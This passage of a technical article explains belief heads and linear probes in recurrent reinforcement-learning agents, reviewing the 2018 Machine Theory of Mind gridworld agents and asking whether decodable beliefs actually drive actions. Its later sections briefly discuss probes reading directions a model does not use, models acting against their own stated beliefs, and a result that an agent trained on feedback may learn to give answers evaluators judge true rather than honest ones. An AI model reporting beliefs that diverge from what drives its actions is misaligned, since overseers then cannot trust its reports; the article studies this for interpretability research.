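# Reading an agent's beliefs from its recurrent state, and testing whether the reports match what drives its actions

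## Beliefs, hidden states and output heads

An agent that sees only part of its surroundings has to act on what it saw earlier. If the agent is a neural network, its memory is a list or grid of unlabelled numbers that it carries from one moment to the next. Researchers can train a small extra output network, called a belief head, to turn these numbers into probabilities, such as a 0.9 probability that the blue object is in one square and a 0.05 probability that it is in another. Even if the head is quite accurate, the agent's behaviour may not depend on the information the head reads out.

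In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) built mazes modeled on the Sally-Anne test, which asks a child where someone believes an object is after it was moved in that person's absence. In a small maze of this kind, an agent might earn a reward for reaching a blue object. It sees the object but has to visit another square first, and while it is there the object moves to a new place without the agent seeing it. The agent then walks back to the old place, and its belief head also gives the old place as the object's location.

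Agreement between the head's report and the agent's walk back isn't enough to show that the report reflects what caused the walk, because both depend on the same earlier sighting. That sighting may have left a single trace in memory that feeds both the head and the part of the agent that picks actions. Or it may have left two traces, one for each, in which case the report would match the behaviour only as long as the two traces happened to match.

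### Partial observability, history and belief

Agents like this one learn by reinforcement learning. They act, the environment returns a numerical reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the network so that actions leading to more reward become more likely. The policy is the part of the agent that turns its memory and its current observation into action probabilities. (Theoretical papers often use "policy" for the whole mapping from past observations to actions, memory included.)

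Partial observability means that the current observation is not enough to determine the state of the world. The usual model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has a set of world states s, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) giving the probability that action a takes the world from s to s′, an observation rule O(o | s′) giving the probability of observing o in state s′, and a reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent never receives s. It has only its history, the sequence of all its observations and actions so far, which grows at every step.

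The belief summarizes the history as one number per world state, the probability that the world is in that state given everything the agent has observed and done. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, found that keeping only the most probable state is insufficient in general, although it takes less computation. For example, a lost robot should sometimes stop and look for a landmark, but a single best guess doesn't show that the robot is lost.

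### Updating a belief

Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b, the last action a and the new observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′) × Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Z

The sum is the predicted belief, found by applying the transition rule to the old belief before the agent takes the new observation into account. The factor in front is the likelihood, which gives more weight to states in which that observation was more probable. Dividing by Z, the total of these products over all s′, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

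Suppose an object is in one of three cells. At every step it stays put with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two cells with probability 0.05. The agent has just seen the object in cell 1, and then looks elsewhere for one step. At the next step it looks at cell 1 and sees nothing. When the object is in the cell the agent is looking at, the agent misses it with probability 0.2.

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 |
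|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after the sighting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step 1: predict (the agent sees none of the cells, so the likelihoods are equal and change nothing) | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step 2: predict | 0.815 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| Step 2: multiply by the likelihood of seeing nothing (0.2, 1, 1) | 0.163 | 0.0925 | 0.0925 |
| Step 2: normalise (divide by 0.348) | 0.468 | 0.266 | 0.266 |

The 0.815 is the sum of 0.9 × 0.9, the probability that the object stayed put twice, and 0.05 × 0.05 for each of the two cells it could have jumped to and back from. Cell 1 remains the most likely location even after the agent looks there and sees nothing. With perfect eyesight, the likelihood for cell 1 would be 0, and the belief would become (0, 0.5, 0.5).

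Step 1 is a small version of the maze scene. Even if the object did jump, the agent could not see it, so the correct belief still puts 0.9 on the old cell. Because a belief can be exactly right given the evidence but wrong about the world, a belief head has to be judged against the exact posterior (the belief that Bayes' rule gives from the known rules of the environment) and not just the object's true location. In the mazes of Rabinowitz and colleagues, the unseen swap happened with probability 0.1, so an agent that had seen the blue object and missed the swap should have kept at least nine tenths of its belief on the old square.

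The same procedure works when the agent doesn't know its own position. Kaelbling and colleagues put an agent in a row of four cells, where the third is the goal and the other three look identical. Each move has a one in ten chance of going the wrong way. The agent starts with a third of its belief on each non-goal cell. After it moves east and does not see the goal, its belief is (0.100, 0.450, 0, 0.450). After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, it puts 0.736 on the fourth cell. Both updates use the transition rule and the fact that the agent did not see the goal.

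### Why the belief is enough

The belief throws away most of the history, including the order of events, and an optimal agent never misses what it threw away. This is the sufficiency result. In the notation of Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, let Q(history, a) be the expected future reward (with later rewards discounted) for taking action a now and acting optimally ever after. Then

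Q(history, a) = Q(belief computed from that history, a)

for every history and every action. So the optimal action depends on the history only through the belief. The reason is that any two histories with the same belief lead to the same probabilities for future states, observations and costs under any sequence of actions, as *Finite Memory Belief Approximation for Optimal Control* (2026) spells out. Nothing that happens later can make the difference between the two histories matter.

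In the tiger problem, a toy example from Kaelbling and colleagues, an agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and one with a prize. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent may also listen, for a reward of −1, and each time it hears the tiger on the correct side with probability 0.85. An agent that has heard "left, right, left" has the same belief as one that has heard "left" once. Both assign probability 0.85 to the tiger being on the left, and both should listen again. If an agent has heard the tiger on the left two more times than on the right, that probability is about 0.97, and the optimal policy is to open the right-hand door.

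### What a recurrent network has to keep

Exact beliefs need the rules T and O, which a learning agent usually lacks, and in large worlds they cost too much to compute. The common substitute is a recurrent network, which processes its inputs one step at a time and passes a vector or grid of numbers, the hidden state h_t, on to the next step. (Some papers use "hidden state" for the unseen state of the world. "World state" is the safer name for that.) Lambrechts and colleagues set the two updates side by side:

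h_t = u(h_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

b_t = f(b_{t−1}, a_{t−1}, o_t)

Here u is whatever function the network has learned, and f is the Bayesian update. Both take the same inputs in the same order and produce a summary that has to serve for all later decisions. If training has brought the policy close to optimal, h_t must carry whatever part of the belief the optimal actions depend on. This is a reason to expect belief-like information in h_t, and Lambrechts and colleagues found that it increased over training.

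An agent can act optimally without representing the whole belief. In the tiger problem, an optimal controller can do without probabilities and simply keep listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. Kaelbling and colleagues derive this rule as a small graph of memory states, which amounts to a counter. A belief head trained on that counter could still report the belief perfectly, because each value of the counter corresponds to exactly one belief (0.5, 0.85 or 0.97 on the favoured side). The head would only need to learn a lookup table, and its output would look like Bayesian reasoning even though the controller only counts.

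In other tasks the memory can drop part of the belief altogether, because a policy only needs to keep the distinctions that change some action, now or later. If the agent in the three-cell example only ever looks at cell 1, and only ever decides whether to walk there or go home, it needs the probability of cell 1 but can forget how the remaining probability divides between cells 2 and 3. An agent that will have to search those two cells later must remember the division, even if it makes no difference to the next move.

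Meng, Austin and Achim (2026), in *Hilbert States for Decision-Making under Partial Observability*, work out one case exactly. The agent has two actions. Each action sends an object to an uncertain landing point Y in the plane, and the cost is the squared distance from Y to a goal g. Given the history, the expected cost of an action is E|Y|² − 2g·E[Y] + |g|². Subtract one action's cost from the other's and the |g|² cancels:

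cost difference = κ − 2g·d

where κ is the difference between the two values of E|Y|², and d is the difference between the two average landing points. Since d has two coordinates, three numbers pick the best action for every possible goal, however many world states the belief spreads over. A network that kept only those three numbers would act as well as the observations allow, and no head could recover the full belief from it.

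As Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, the sufficiency result shows that belief can support optimal action, not that optimal action requires it. Nayebi's theorems establish what good performance does require, and a small example shows the core of the argument. Suppose two histories call for opposite bets, and after each one the better bet wins with probability 0.8 and the worse one with probability 0.2. An agent whose memory is identical after both histories has to bet the same way after both. If it always makes one bet, it loses nothing after one history and three quarters of the best achievable success rate after the other, an average loss of 0.375. Mixing the bets at random gives the same average. An agent that loses less than that must therefore have different memories after the two histories. The argument applies only if the agent's tasks include such a bet.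 Histories that differ only in ways no task tests can leave the agent with the same memory without hurting its performance.

That freedom seems to affect what the network retains. When Lambrechts and colleagues added variables with no bearing on reward, the hidden state's information about them fell as training went on. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (Gupta, Crowe and colleagues, 2026) compares policies given various compressed versions of an explicit belief on eight tasks. It reports that a version that allows accurate reconstruction of the belief is not necessarily a good input for control. These results matter for a head that has to report the location of every object in a maze when the agent earns a reward for only some of them. Training on reward alone may do little to make the network remember more about the other objects than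 which places to avoid.

### Heads and probes

A head is an output network that takes the hidden state h_t as input. The policy is one such head, and many agents have another that estimates future reward. A belief head is an additional head whose output is the reported belief. For one object that could be in any of three cells, the simplest version multiplies h_t by a matrix of learned weights to get three scores z₁, z₂ and z₃, then turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j). During training, a simulator supplies the object's true cell, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the probability assigned to that cell.

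A probe can have exactly the same form as an output head, but researchers fit it after the network has been trained. They record the network's hidden states over many runs, then fit a classifier or regression to those recordings without changing the network. A linear probe, the most common kind, computes only weighted sums of the recorded numbers. Because the network stays fixed, fitting a probe cannot add information to h_t, whereas training a head alongside the agent can if the head's training signal reaches the shared network.

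### Decodable and used

Information is decodable if a head or probe can recover it from the hidden state h_t. This definition doesn't cover whether the policy uses the information, so even a perfectly accurate belief head shows only that the information was available.

An agent uses information in its hidden state h_t if changing that information changes its action the way we would expect from the new content. A change in behavior isn't enough, because almost any damage to h_t will change what an agent does. If the agent starts bumping into walls, that doesn't show it relied on a memory of the blue object. Suppose the hidden state is two numbers, each recording the cell where the agent last saw the object. The output head reads the first number and the policy reads the second, so the report and the destination agree on every ordinary run. If we change the first number from 1 to 3, the head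 reports cell 3 but the agent still walks to cell 1. If we change only the second number from 1 to 3, the agent walks to cell 3 but the head still reports cell 1. The object's location can be decoded from either number, but the agent uses only the second to choose its actions.

Something like this split also occurs in trained networks, though less cleanly. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) studied a linear probe that reads from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model, whether a statement is true. The study broke the activations down into many recurring patterns, called features, and removed some of them while the model answered "True" or "False". Removing 16 features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped 13% of the answers. Removing 16 that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, but changed the probe's output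 about five times as much as removing the shared features did. Removing 16 random features flipped 1%. Gemma is not a recurrent maze agent, so the result is little help in estimating how often the split arises in one, but it shows that the directions a probe weights most heavily can be a poor guide to what the behaviour depends on.

Sometimes a model's action visibly contradicts its reported beliefs. In *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs*, Sin, Feng and colleagues (2026) had models that process images and text write down which answers were still possible before each move, such as when finding an object under one of four cups. On turns where the evidence was insufficient and the model had listed several possible answers, it still committed to one between 3% and 68% of the time, depending on the model and the task. These reports are written sentences rather than the output of a belief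 head, but the mismatch is easy to spot because the action conflicts with the report. The maze scene is harder to judge, since the report and the action there point to the same square.

In the agents of Rabinowitz and colleagues, the report is never an input to the policy, so it cannot have sent the agent back. The information in h_t that the head reads could have. To test this, a researcher would have to edit h_t partway through the run so that it records the blue object in a different corner, then watch where the agent goes. If the agent goes to the new corner, it is using its memory of the object's location. If the head reports the new corner but the agent walks to the old square, the head was reading information that the agent's walk did not depend on.

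## The 2018 gridworld agents and their belief head

Rabinowitz and colleagues wanted the belief head's reports as training data for an observer, so they did not test whether the reports matched what drove the agent's actions. The observer is a second network that watches an agent move through a maze and predicts what the agent will do and what it believes. It learned to predict beliefs from examples that the belief head produced.

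### The mazes

Each maze is an 11 × 11 grid with four coloured objects, a subgoal and up to six walls, which run between random endpoints and may be diagonal. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, or stays where it is, and it consumes an object by walking onto it. Consuming the subgoal does not end the episode, but consuming any of the four coloured objects does, so the paper calls them terminal objects. Episodes also stop after 51 steps. The random walls sometimes trap the agent, and the episode can then end only at this limit.

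| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Consuming the subgoal | 1 |
| Consuming the preferred terminal object | 1 |
| Consuming any other terminal object | 0 |
| Each move | −0.005 |
| Walking into a wall | −0.05 |
| Ending the episode without consuming a terminal object | a further penalty |

An agent that goes straight to its preferred object earns 1 and ends the episode, but it can earn nearly 2 by visiting the subgoal first. Fifty moves reduce the reward by only 0.25, so the agent usually earns more if it walks past the preferred object, collects the subgoal and comes back.

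When the agent steps onto the subgoal, there is a 0.1 chance that the four terminal objects instantly swap places at random. The paper does not specify whether a swap can leave an object where it was, so anyone rebuilding the maze has to choose. If all 24 arrangements are equally likely, a given object keeps its place in a quarter of the swaps. An agent that saw the blue object earlier, and cannot see any of the objects' squares when it reaches the subgoal, should then assign a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.925 to the blue object being on its old square.

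### What each agent sees

An observation has nine 11 × 11 layers. Four mark empty squares, walls, the agent and squares out of view, and the other five mark the objects, including the subgoal. Sighted agents see a 3 × 3, 5 × 5, 7 × 7 or 9 × 9 window centred on their own position. Blind agents receive only their previous action and reward. With a 5 × 5 window, an agent standing on the subgoal sees a swap only if it changes something within two squares. With a 9 × 9 window, the limit is four squares.

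The layers always cover the whole maze in fixed coordinates, and one of them marks the agent, so a sighted agent never has to work out where it is. The belief head only has to track the objects, which is easier than what it would have to do for the lost robot in the last section.

Rabinowitz and colleagues trained 660 networks, using 33 random seeds for each combination of five fields of view, two kinds of network (with and without memory) and two depths. From each group of 33, they kept the 20 with the highest average return, then used ten to train the observer and ten to test it. Because they selected for return, a network with poor beliefs could be included if it collected enough objects.

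They then got four agents from each network by relabelling its inputs. If a network has learned to seek the blue object, putting the pink object's layer in the blue layer's position makes it behave like an agent that prefers pink. This turned ten networks into 40 agents, though only ten sets of weights were trained independently. Anyone using this method also has to relabel the belief head's outputs, or the "blue" report will describe the pink object.

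### The network and its extra training tasks

The agents follow the design of UNREAL, a reinforcement learning agent that Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*. In UNREAL, a convolutional network processes each observation and passes the result to an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network with learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. The policy head and a value head, which estimates future reward, take the LSTM's hidden state as input. Training makes an action more likely if it led to more reward than the value head estimated, and less likely if it led to less.

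UNREAL also trains the network on additional tasks. In one, the agent learns which actions would most change each region of its visual input. In another, it predicts the next reward from three recent frames. The full loss is a weighted sum:

L = L_A3C + λ_VR L_VR + λ_PC Σ_c L_Q(c) + λ_RP L_RP

L_A3C is the basic reinforcement learning loss for the policy and value heads, including a bonus for varied actions. L_VR trains the value estimate again on stored experience, L_Q(c) is the loss for learning to change region c of the input, L_RP is the reward prediction loss, and the λs are weights. Rabinowitz and colleagues don't list which of these tasks they kept or what weights they used, which an exact replication would need.

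The extra tasks can greatly improve an agent even though the policy never uses their outputs. The reward predictor, for example, exists only to shape the features that the rest of the network uses. On a set of three-dimensional maze tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues found that UNREAL reached 87% of expert human performance on average, against 54% for the same agent without the extra tasks, and learned about ten times as fast. The belief head plays the same role in the 2018 agents, but it needs the simulator to supply the objects' true locations, whereas UNREAL's tasks use only the agent's experience.

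For the agents with memory, Rabinowitz and colleagues replaced the ordinary LSTM with a convolutional one, a design from *Convolutional LSTM Network* (2015), which used it to forecast rainfall. An ordinary LSTM keeps its hidden state as a vector with no spatial layout. A convolutional LSTM keeps a grid with several numbers at each square, and updates each square from the numbers in and around it. This suits a maze because the network can store a sighting of the blue object at the square where the object was. It probably also makes locations easy to decode, since a head can read the object's location from where the sighting is stored in the grid.

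### The belief head

The belief head is a convolutional network applied to the LSTM's output, with three layers, 32 channels and ReLU nonlinearities (which set negative values to zero). For each of the five objects, it gives a separate softmax distribution over the 121 squares and a 122nd outcome, "absent". Consuming a terminal object ends the episode, so "absent" presumably matters mainly for the subgoal after the agent has consumed it.

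A purely convolutional network outputs one score per square, so it has no output for "absent". The paper doesn't explain how the agents' head produces the "absent" score. Someone rebuilding the head could copy the observer's belief head, which has the same output format. For each object, a convolutional branch gives the 121 location scores, a fully connected branch gives the "absent" score, and the softmax runs over all 122.

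Writing s*_k for the true location of object k at a given step, and b_k(s) for the probability that the head gives to location s, the belief loss is

L_belief = −Σ_k log b_k(s*_k)

which is the cross-entropy between the reported belief and the true state of the world. Rabinowitz and colleagues added this to the agent's training loss with a weight, and tried weights of 0.5, 2 and 5. If the objects swap out of view, the label is the new square, even though the agent had no way of knowing about it. Over many episodes the loss still favours the old square in such cases, because that is where the object usually is.

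A head that spreads its probability evenly has a loss of log 122, or about 4.8, for each object and 24 for all five. A weight of 5 raises that to 120, while the best possible return in the task is below 2. Losses and returns are not directly comparable, because the network changes according to the gradient, but the belief task was not a minor addition in early training. The paper calls belief prediction an auxiliary task and mentions nothing that would stop its gradient from reaching the LSTM, so training the head very likely changed the memory that the policy reads.

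Five separate distributions also can't show how the objects' locations depend on one another. Suppose an agent has seen all four terminal objects, visits the subgoal, and on its way back finds the pink object in the blue object's old square. The agent can now be certain that a swap happened. If all arrangements were equally likely, the probability that the green object is still in its old place drops from 0.925 to 1/3, although the agent hasn't looked there. The head can report this new probability, but the network has to compute the consequences for each object before the head reads the hidden state.

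### The recipe

These steps rebuild the agents with memory and their belief head, with the settings that Rabinowitz and colleagues give:

1. Generate an 11 × 11 maze with zero to six random walls, four terminal objects, a subgoal and an agent. Reset the hidden state.
2. Build the nine observation layers and mask everything outside the agent's window.
3. Pass the observation through a convolutional network with 64 channels and either two or four layers, then through the convolutional LSTM, to get h_t.
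4. From h_t, compute the probabilities of the five actions, the value estimate and the five belief distributions.
5. Store the true location of every object at this step as the label for the belief head.
6. Sample an action and apply it. If the agent lands on the subgoal, permute the four terminal objects with probability 0.1.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until the agent consumes a terminal object or runs out of time.
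8. Add the weighted belief loss to the reinforcement learning loss, which includes an entropy term with weight 0.005 to encourage exploration. Propagate the gradient back through the whole episode and update all the weights with the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵.
9. Continue for more than 100 million steps, using 16 parallel workers.
10. Run the trained agent on new mazes and record its observations, actions and reported beliefs.

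Because of step 8, an error in a report near the end of an episode can change how the network learns to store sightings from near the beginning. If the gradient reached back only a few time steps, training would do little to make the network remember objects it had seen long before.

### How the reports responded to swaps

Rabinowitz and colleagues tested whether the reports followed what the agents had seen by comparing reports with and without a swap at the moment the agent consumed the subgoal. The reported locations changed when the swap happened within the agent's field of view, but not when it happened outside.

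The paper also measures this over many mazes with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. Reports from agents with a 9 × 9 window changed in response to more distant swaps than reports from agents with a 3 × 3 window. (The better-known Kullback-Leibler divergence gave similar results but noisier estimates, because the beliefs put almost no probability on most squares.) The same comparison for the agents' actions showed a similar pattern.

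The design guaranteed the result for unseen swaps. Until the agent moves on and sees more of the maze, it receives the same inputs whether or not the objects have swapped, so its hidden state and its report are also the same, and even an untrained head would pass. The visible swaps are more informative, because a head that kept reporting where each object was first seen would have failed. But a divergence measures only how much a report changed. If the blue object moves to a new square and the report moves confidently to the wrong square, the divergence can be as large as for a correct report.

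### "Not causal"

Rabinowitz and colleagues write that "these reported beliefs are not *causal* to the agents' policy", and explain that the beliefs are read out from the hidden state that the policy also uses. In the conference version, they write that the reports are "just a readout from the LSTM state, so are not causal". The "so" shows that they inferred this from the network's architecture, not from an experiment.

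The remark doesn't settle whether the policy uses the information the head reads, or whether the head influenced the policy during training. The output of UNREAL's reward predictor isn't causal to the policy in this sense either, but the agent would have learned different behaviour without the predictor.

The paper has no experiment that would settle these questions. Rabinowitz and colleagues never edit the hidden state to see whether the report and the action change together. They don't train matched agents without the belief loss, so their results can't separate memory the agents needed for reward from memory the belief loss added. They also don't check whether the agents' behaviour differs across the three loss weights, which span a tenfold range and so offered a convenient test.

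The paper also gives no accuracy or calibration figure for the agents' own reports. It shows that the reports change when they should, but not how often the most probable square is the right one, or whether an object is in a given square nine times out of ten when the head reports 0.9. The paper describes the agents as "competent at the task" but "not optimal", so we can't assume that their reports were close to the exact posterior.

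These gaps matter less for the authors' purpose. The agents' reports needed to differ in sensible ways according to what each agent could see, so that an observer would have something to learn.

### The observer that learned from the reports

The observer, called ToMnet (for "theory of mind", the ability to attribute mental states to others), has three parts. A character network compresses an agent's past episodes (four in the maze experiments) into a short list of numbers that can capture lasting traits, such as how far the agent sees and which object it prefers. A mental-state network summarizes the current episode so far. A prediction network combines both summaries with the current state of the maze to predict the agent's next action, which objects it will consume, where it will spend its time, and the output of its belief head.

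ToMnet's input shows the entire maze, including swaps that the agent misses. It doesn't include the agent's field of view, rewards or hidden state. To predict a false belief, ToMnet has to infer from the agent's past behaviour how far the agent can see, and then which events the agent has missed.

For belief prediction, the loss is the cross-entropy between the agent's report b_k and ToMnet's prediction b̂_k:

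L = −Σ_k Σ_s b_k(s) log b̂_k(s)

This resembles the loss for the agent's own belief head, except that ToMnet learns from the agent's report instead of the object's true location. ToMnet's loss is therefore lower when it predicts the agent's mistakes. For example, if the blue object has moved unseen, the agent's head might give 0.9 to the old square and 0.1 to the new one. ToMnet's loss for that object is 0.33 if it predicts exactly those numbers, and 2.08 if it reverses them, giving 0.9 to the square where the object really is.

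Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a single ToMnet on agents with several fields of view, for two million batches of 16 examples, giving equal weight to each kind of prediction. For agents it had not seen before, it predicted that a visible swap would change the agent's report and an invisible one would not. It also learned that agents with a 9 × 9 window update their beliefs over a longer range than agents with a 3 × 3 window. However, it wrongly predicted some change in the reports for swaps slightly too far away for the agent to see.

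The pattern was much the same when the authors trained ToMnet only on episodes without swaps. The agents had still learned in mazes with swaps, but ToMnet had never seen one, so it can't simply have memorised how agents react to them. It must have learned something more general about how the reports depend on what an agent has been near. It is harder to tell how accurate its belief predictions were, because the paper presents them as examples and curves, and its table of prediction losses covers actions, consumption and the places agents visit, but not beliefs.

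The authors describe the reported beliefs as "what the agent would say about the world if it were asked". From these labels, ToMnet can learn at most to predict what the belief head reports. If the head and the policy drew on separate memory traces, ToMnet would learn to predict reports based on the head's trace, so a correct prediction isn't evidence about what drove the agent's actions.

### Where belief labels come from outside the gridworld

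Rabinowitz and colleagues thought this way of predicting beliefs would probably not scale, for two reasons. First, it assumes access to other agents' beliefs during training, which they describe as a "rich communication channel" between the agent and the observer; the channel between people is much sparser. Second, it assumes that an observer can predict beliefs about everything in the world at once. That takes 610 numbers for five objects with 122 outcomes each, but a person's beliefs about an ordinary street can't be listed this way. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that a future observer might instead form a compact summary of someone's beliefs and use it to answer questions as they arise.

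They suggest that an observer could make up for the shortage of labels by learning from its own mental states. Bianco and Ognibene (2022) tried this in *Robot Learning Theory of Mind through Self-Observation*. Their agent searches an 11 × 11 grid for a target. Its planner includes a Bayesian filter that holds an explicit probability for each possible target location. The observer learns from these probabilities, recorded while its own control system does the task, and then has to predict where other agents are heading.

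Learning to predict beliefs slightly improved predictions of the target. With 25 training maps, accuracy was 69.5% for observers that also learned beliefs and 67.6% for those that didn't. The gain was larger when the searching agent couldn't yet see its target and three distractors were in view: 58.2% against 51.1% with 15 training maps. With 300 maps, however, the observers that learned beliefs did slightly worse in that condition. Bianco and Ognibene think the belief task works mainly as regularisation, which keeps the network from overfitting when data are scarce. In a longer treatment, *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation*, Bianco, Rigato and colleagues (2024) describe the 2018 paper as doubtful about learning from one's own mental states. The 2018 paper does warn that such data may be biased and noisy, but it adds that they might be rich enough.

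Simulators can also supply the labels directly. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulate pedestrians who hold a belief about whether each of 24 places is open. A simulated pedestrian never chooses a destination it believes to be closed, so the labelled belief affects where it goes. The observer's belief head got 76.1% of these beliefs right. Always answering "open" would have scored at least 79%, because no pedestrian believed more than five places to be closed. Doering and colleagues put more weight on the F1 score for places believed closed, which combines the share of those places the head identified with the share of its "closed" answers that were correct. The head's F1 score was 33.3%, compared with zero for always answering "open".

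Doering and colleagues' observer also differs from ToMnet in that it must pass its predicted beliefs to the part that predicts the destination. When they changed the predicted belief about a pedestrian's destination to "closed", the observer gave that destination a lower probability. The edit changes the observer's model of the pedestrian, so it can't show what drives the pedestrian, but the simulator's rules already specify that.

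None of these sources of labels is available for people in ordinary life. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) argues that true labels for human mental states are unavailable in all realistic scenarios and may not even exist. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs for Theory-of-mind Reasoning* (Chen, Cova and colleagues, 2026) does not use such labels. Its model treats the beliefs of people in disaster evacuations as unknown and learns the beliefs that best explain their observed actions. The paper then compares these inferred beliefs with what people separately reported about their own thinking.

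| Observer | What it learns beliefs from | Does the observed agent act on the labelled belief? |
|---|---|---|
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | The output of a belief head on the agent's LSTM | Not on the output itself; whether it uses the same information is untested |
| Bianco and Ognibene | The probabilities in the agent's planner | Yes, the planner uses them to choose actions |
| Doering and colleagues | Beliefs set by the simulator | Yes, they restrict the choice of destination |
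| Chen and colleagues | Observed actions, with no belief labels | The model assumes so |

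## What the training loss makes the head report

In the 2018 mazes, the belief head learned from the objects' true locations, even when the agent had no way of knowing them. Because the head's only input is the agent's memory, the best it can do is learn how often an object turns out to be in each place when the memory is in a given state.

### The report with the lowest loss

Take a single object, and let h be the hidden state h_t at some moment. The same h can come up in many episodes with the object in different places. Let p(s | h) be the probability that the object is at location s on those occasions, and b(s | h) the probability that the head gives to s. The average cross-entropy loss is

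L(h) = −Σ_s p(s | h) log b(s | h)

Adding and subtracting Σ_s p(s | h) log p(s | h) splits it into two parts:

L(h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ b)

The entropy H(p) = −Σ_s p(s | h) log p(s | h) is the uncertainty about the object's location that remains once h is known, and the head can't change it. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(p ‖ b) = Σ_s p(s | h) log [p(s | h) / b(s | h)] is zero if b equals p and positive otherwise. So the loss is lowest when the head reports exactly p(s | h).

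Statisticians call a loss strictly proper if only the true probabilities minimise its average. The log loss has this property, which *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) gives as one reason for building a theory around it. Müller, Hollmann and colleagues (2021), in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference*, prove the same result for networks that learn to make Bayesian predictions from simulated data. Their result requires that the network be able to express the true probabilities, and it covers only inputs that can occur in the training data. Both conditions also apply to belief heads.

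A softmax head reaches this optimum through many small corrections. On each training example, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score z_i is b_i − 1 if the object is at location i, and b_i otherwise. Averaged over examples with the same h, the gradient is b_i − p(i | h), so the corrections cancel out only when the reported probabilities match the frequencies.

### The correct report of a false belief

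Suppose an agent has seen all four terminal objects and then reaches the subgoal with none of their squares in view. If a swap makes all arrangements equally likely, the probability that the blue object is still on its old square is again 0.925, which leaves 0.025 for each of the other three squares.

Each head in the table gives a different probability to the old square and divides the rest equally among the other three. The losses use natural logarithms, so they are in nats.

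| Probability given to the old square | Loss if the object is still there | Loss if it has moved | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.39 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 3.40 | 0.353 |
| 0.925 | 0.08 | 3.69 | 0.349 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 5.70 | 0.437 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 8.01 | 0.601 |

The correct report has an average loss of about 0.35, all of it entropy. A head that assigns probability 0.999 to the old square has an average loss of about 0.60, because its loss is 8 in the 7.5% of cases where the object has moved. If we tested both heads only in episodes without a swap, the overconfident one would look better. The loss is also quite flat near its minimum. The average loss of a head that assigns 0.90 is only 0.004 higher than that of the correct one, so training may be slow to remove that error.

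The agent's inputs are the same whether or not the unseen swap happened, so the correct report is the same too. When the blue object has moved, people would say that the agent has a false belief. The report is still 0.925 for the object's old square and 0.025 for its new one, and no better report is possible from what the agent has seen. A head that put all its probability on the old square would be a worse predictor, even though it might look like a clearer case of false belief.

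### What the loss leaves out

The loss includes the true location and the head's output, but nothing about the policy. It trains the head to predict the true location from the agent's memory. This is a different task from reporting what the agent believes when it acts.

A strictly proper loss doesn't close this gap. Proper scoring rules get people to state their beliefs because a person paid by such a rule already has some degree of confidence and earns the most on average by stating it. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method fails for language models, which can't receive payment and may not care about money. A belief head has a further problem, which is that before training it has no existing belief for the loss to draw out. The loss trains the head to compute whatever function of h best predicts the location.

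That function can even lead the head away from the information the agent uses. Suppose h contains two records of which of four squares the blue object is in. The policy uses a record that is right 80% of the time, but the other record is right 95% of the time. If errors are spread evenly over the other three squares, a head that reads the policy's record has an average loss of at least 0.72, while a head that reads the other record can reach 0.25. Training therefore favours the record the policy does not use, and the report will be more accurate than the estimate the agent acts on.

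Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, found a related failure in a trained network. They studied a small transformer that predicts the next symbol from a process with three hidden states. They could compute the exact posterior after every sequence, so they fitted linear probes to it, then shifted the network's activations along the directions each probe read. If the network used those directions, its predictions should have changed to match the new belief.

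An ordinary least-squares probe decoded the belief with a mean squared error of 0.00009, but after the shift the network's predictions had a mean squared error of 0.21. A ridge probe, which penalizes large weights, had a decoding error about 40 times higher, but its error after the shift was about 110 times lower. So the least-squares probe decoded the belief more accurately but relied on directions the network barely used.

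The cause is visible in the formula for a probe's weight on each principal direction of the activations:

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

Here cov is the direction's covariance with the target, σ² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty. With no penalty, a direction that hardly varies can get a very large weight from a very small covariance. Overfitting to a small sample can't explain the result, because the data included every possible sequence of up to eight symbols. These were linear probes with a squared-error loss, so a convolutional belief head may behave differently, but a low loss doesn't prevent this problem.

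*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes true answers from honest ones, which report the agent's own beliefs. It proves that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if all the feedback is correct. An agent may instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge true. The theorem covers agents that choose their answers as actions, which a belief head doesn't do. The distinction still applies to the head, because the simulator's labels are always correct and the loss rewards only agreement with them.

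### Three meanings of "the agent's belief"

Someone who says a head reports the agent's belief could mean the exact posterior, the best prediction from the agent's memory, or the estimate the policy acts on.

The exact posterior, p(s | history), depends on the whole history, whereas the best prediction from memory, p(s | h), depends only on what the network has kept. Since the history determines h, the two have a simple relation:

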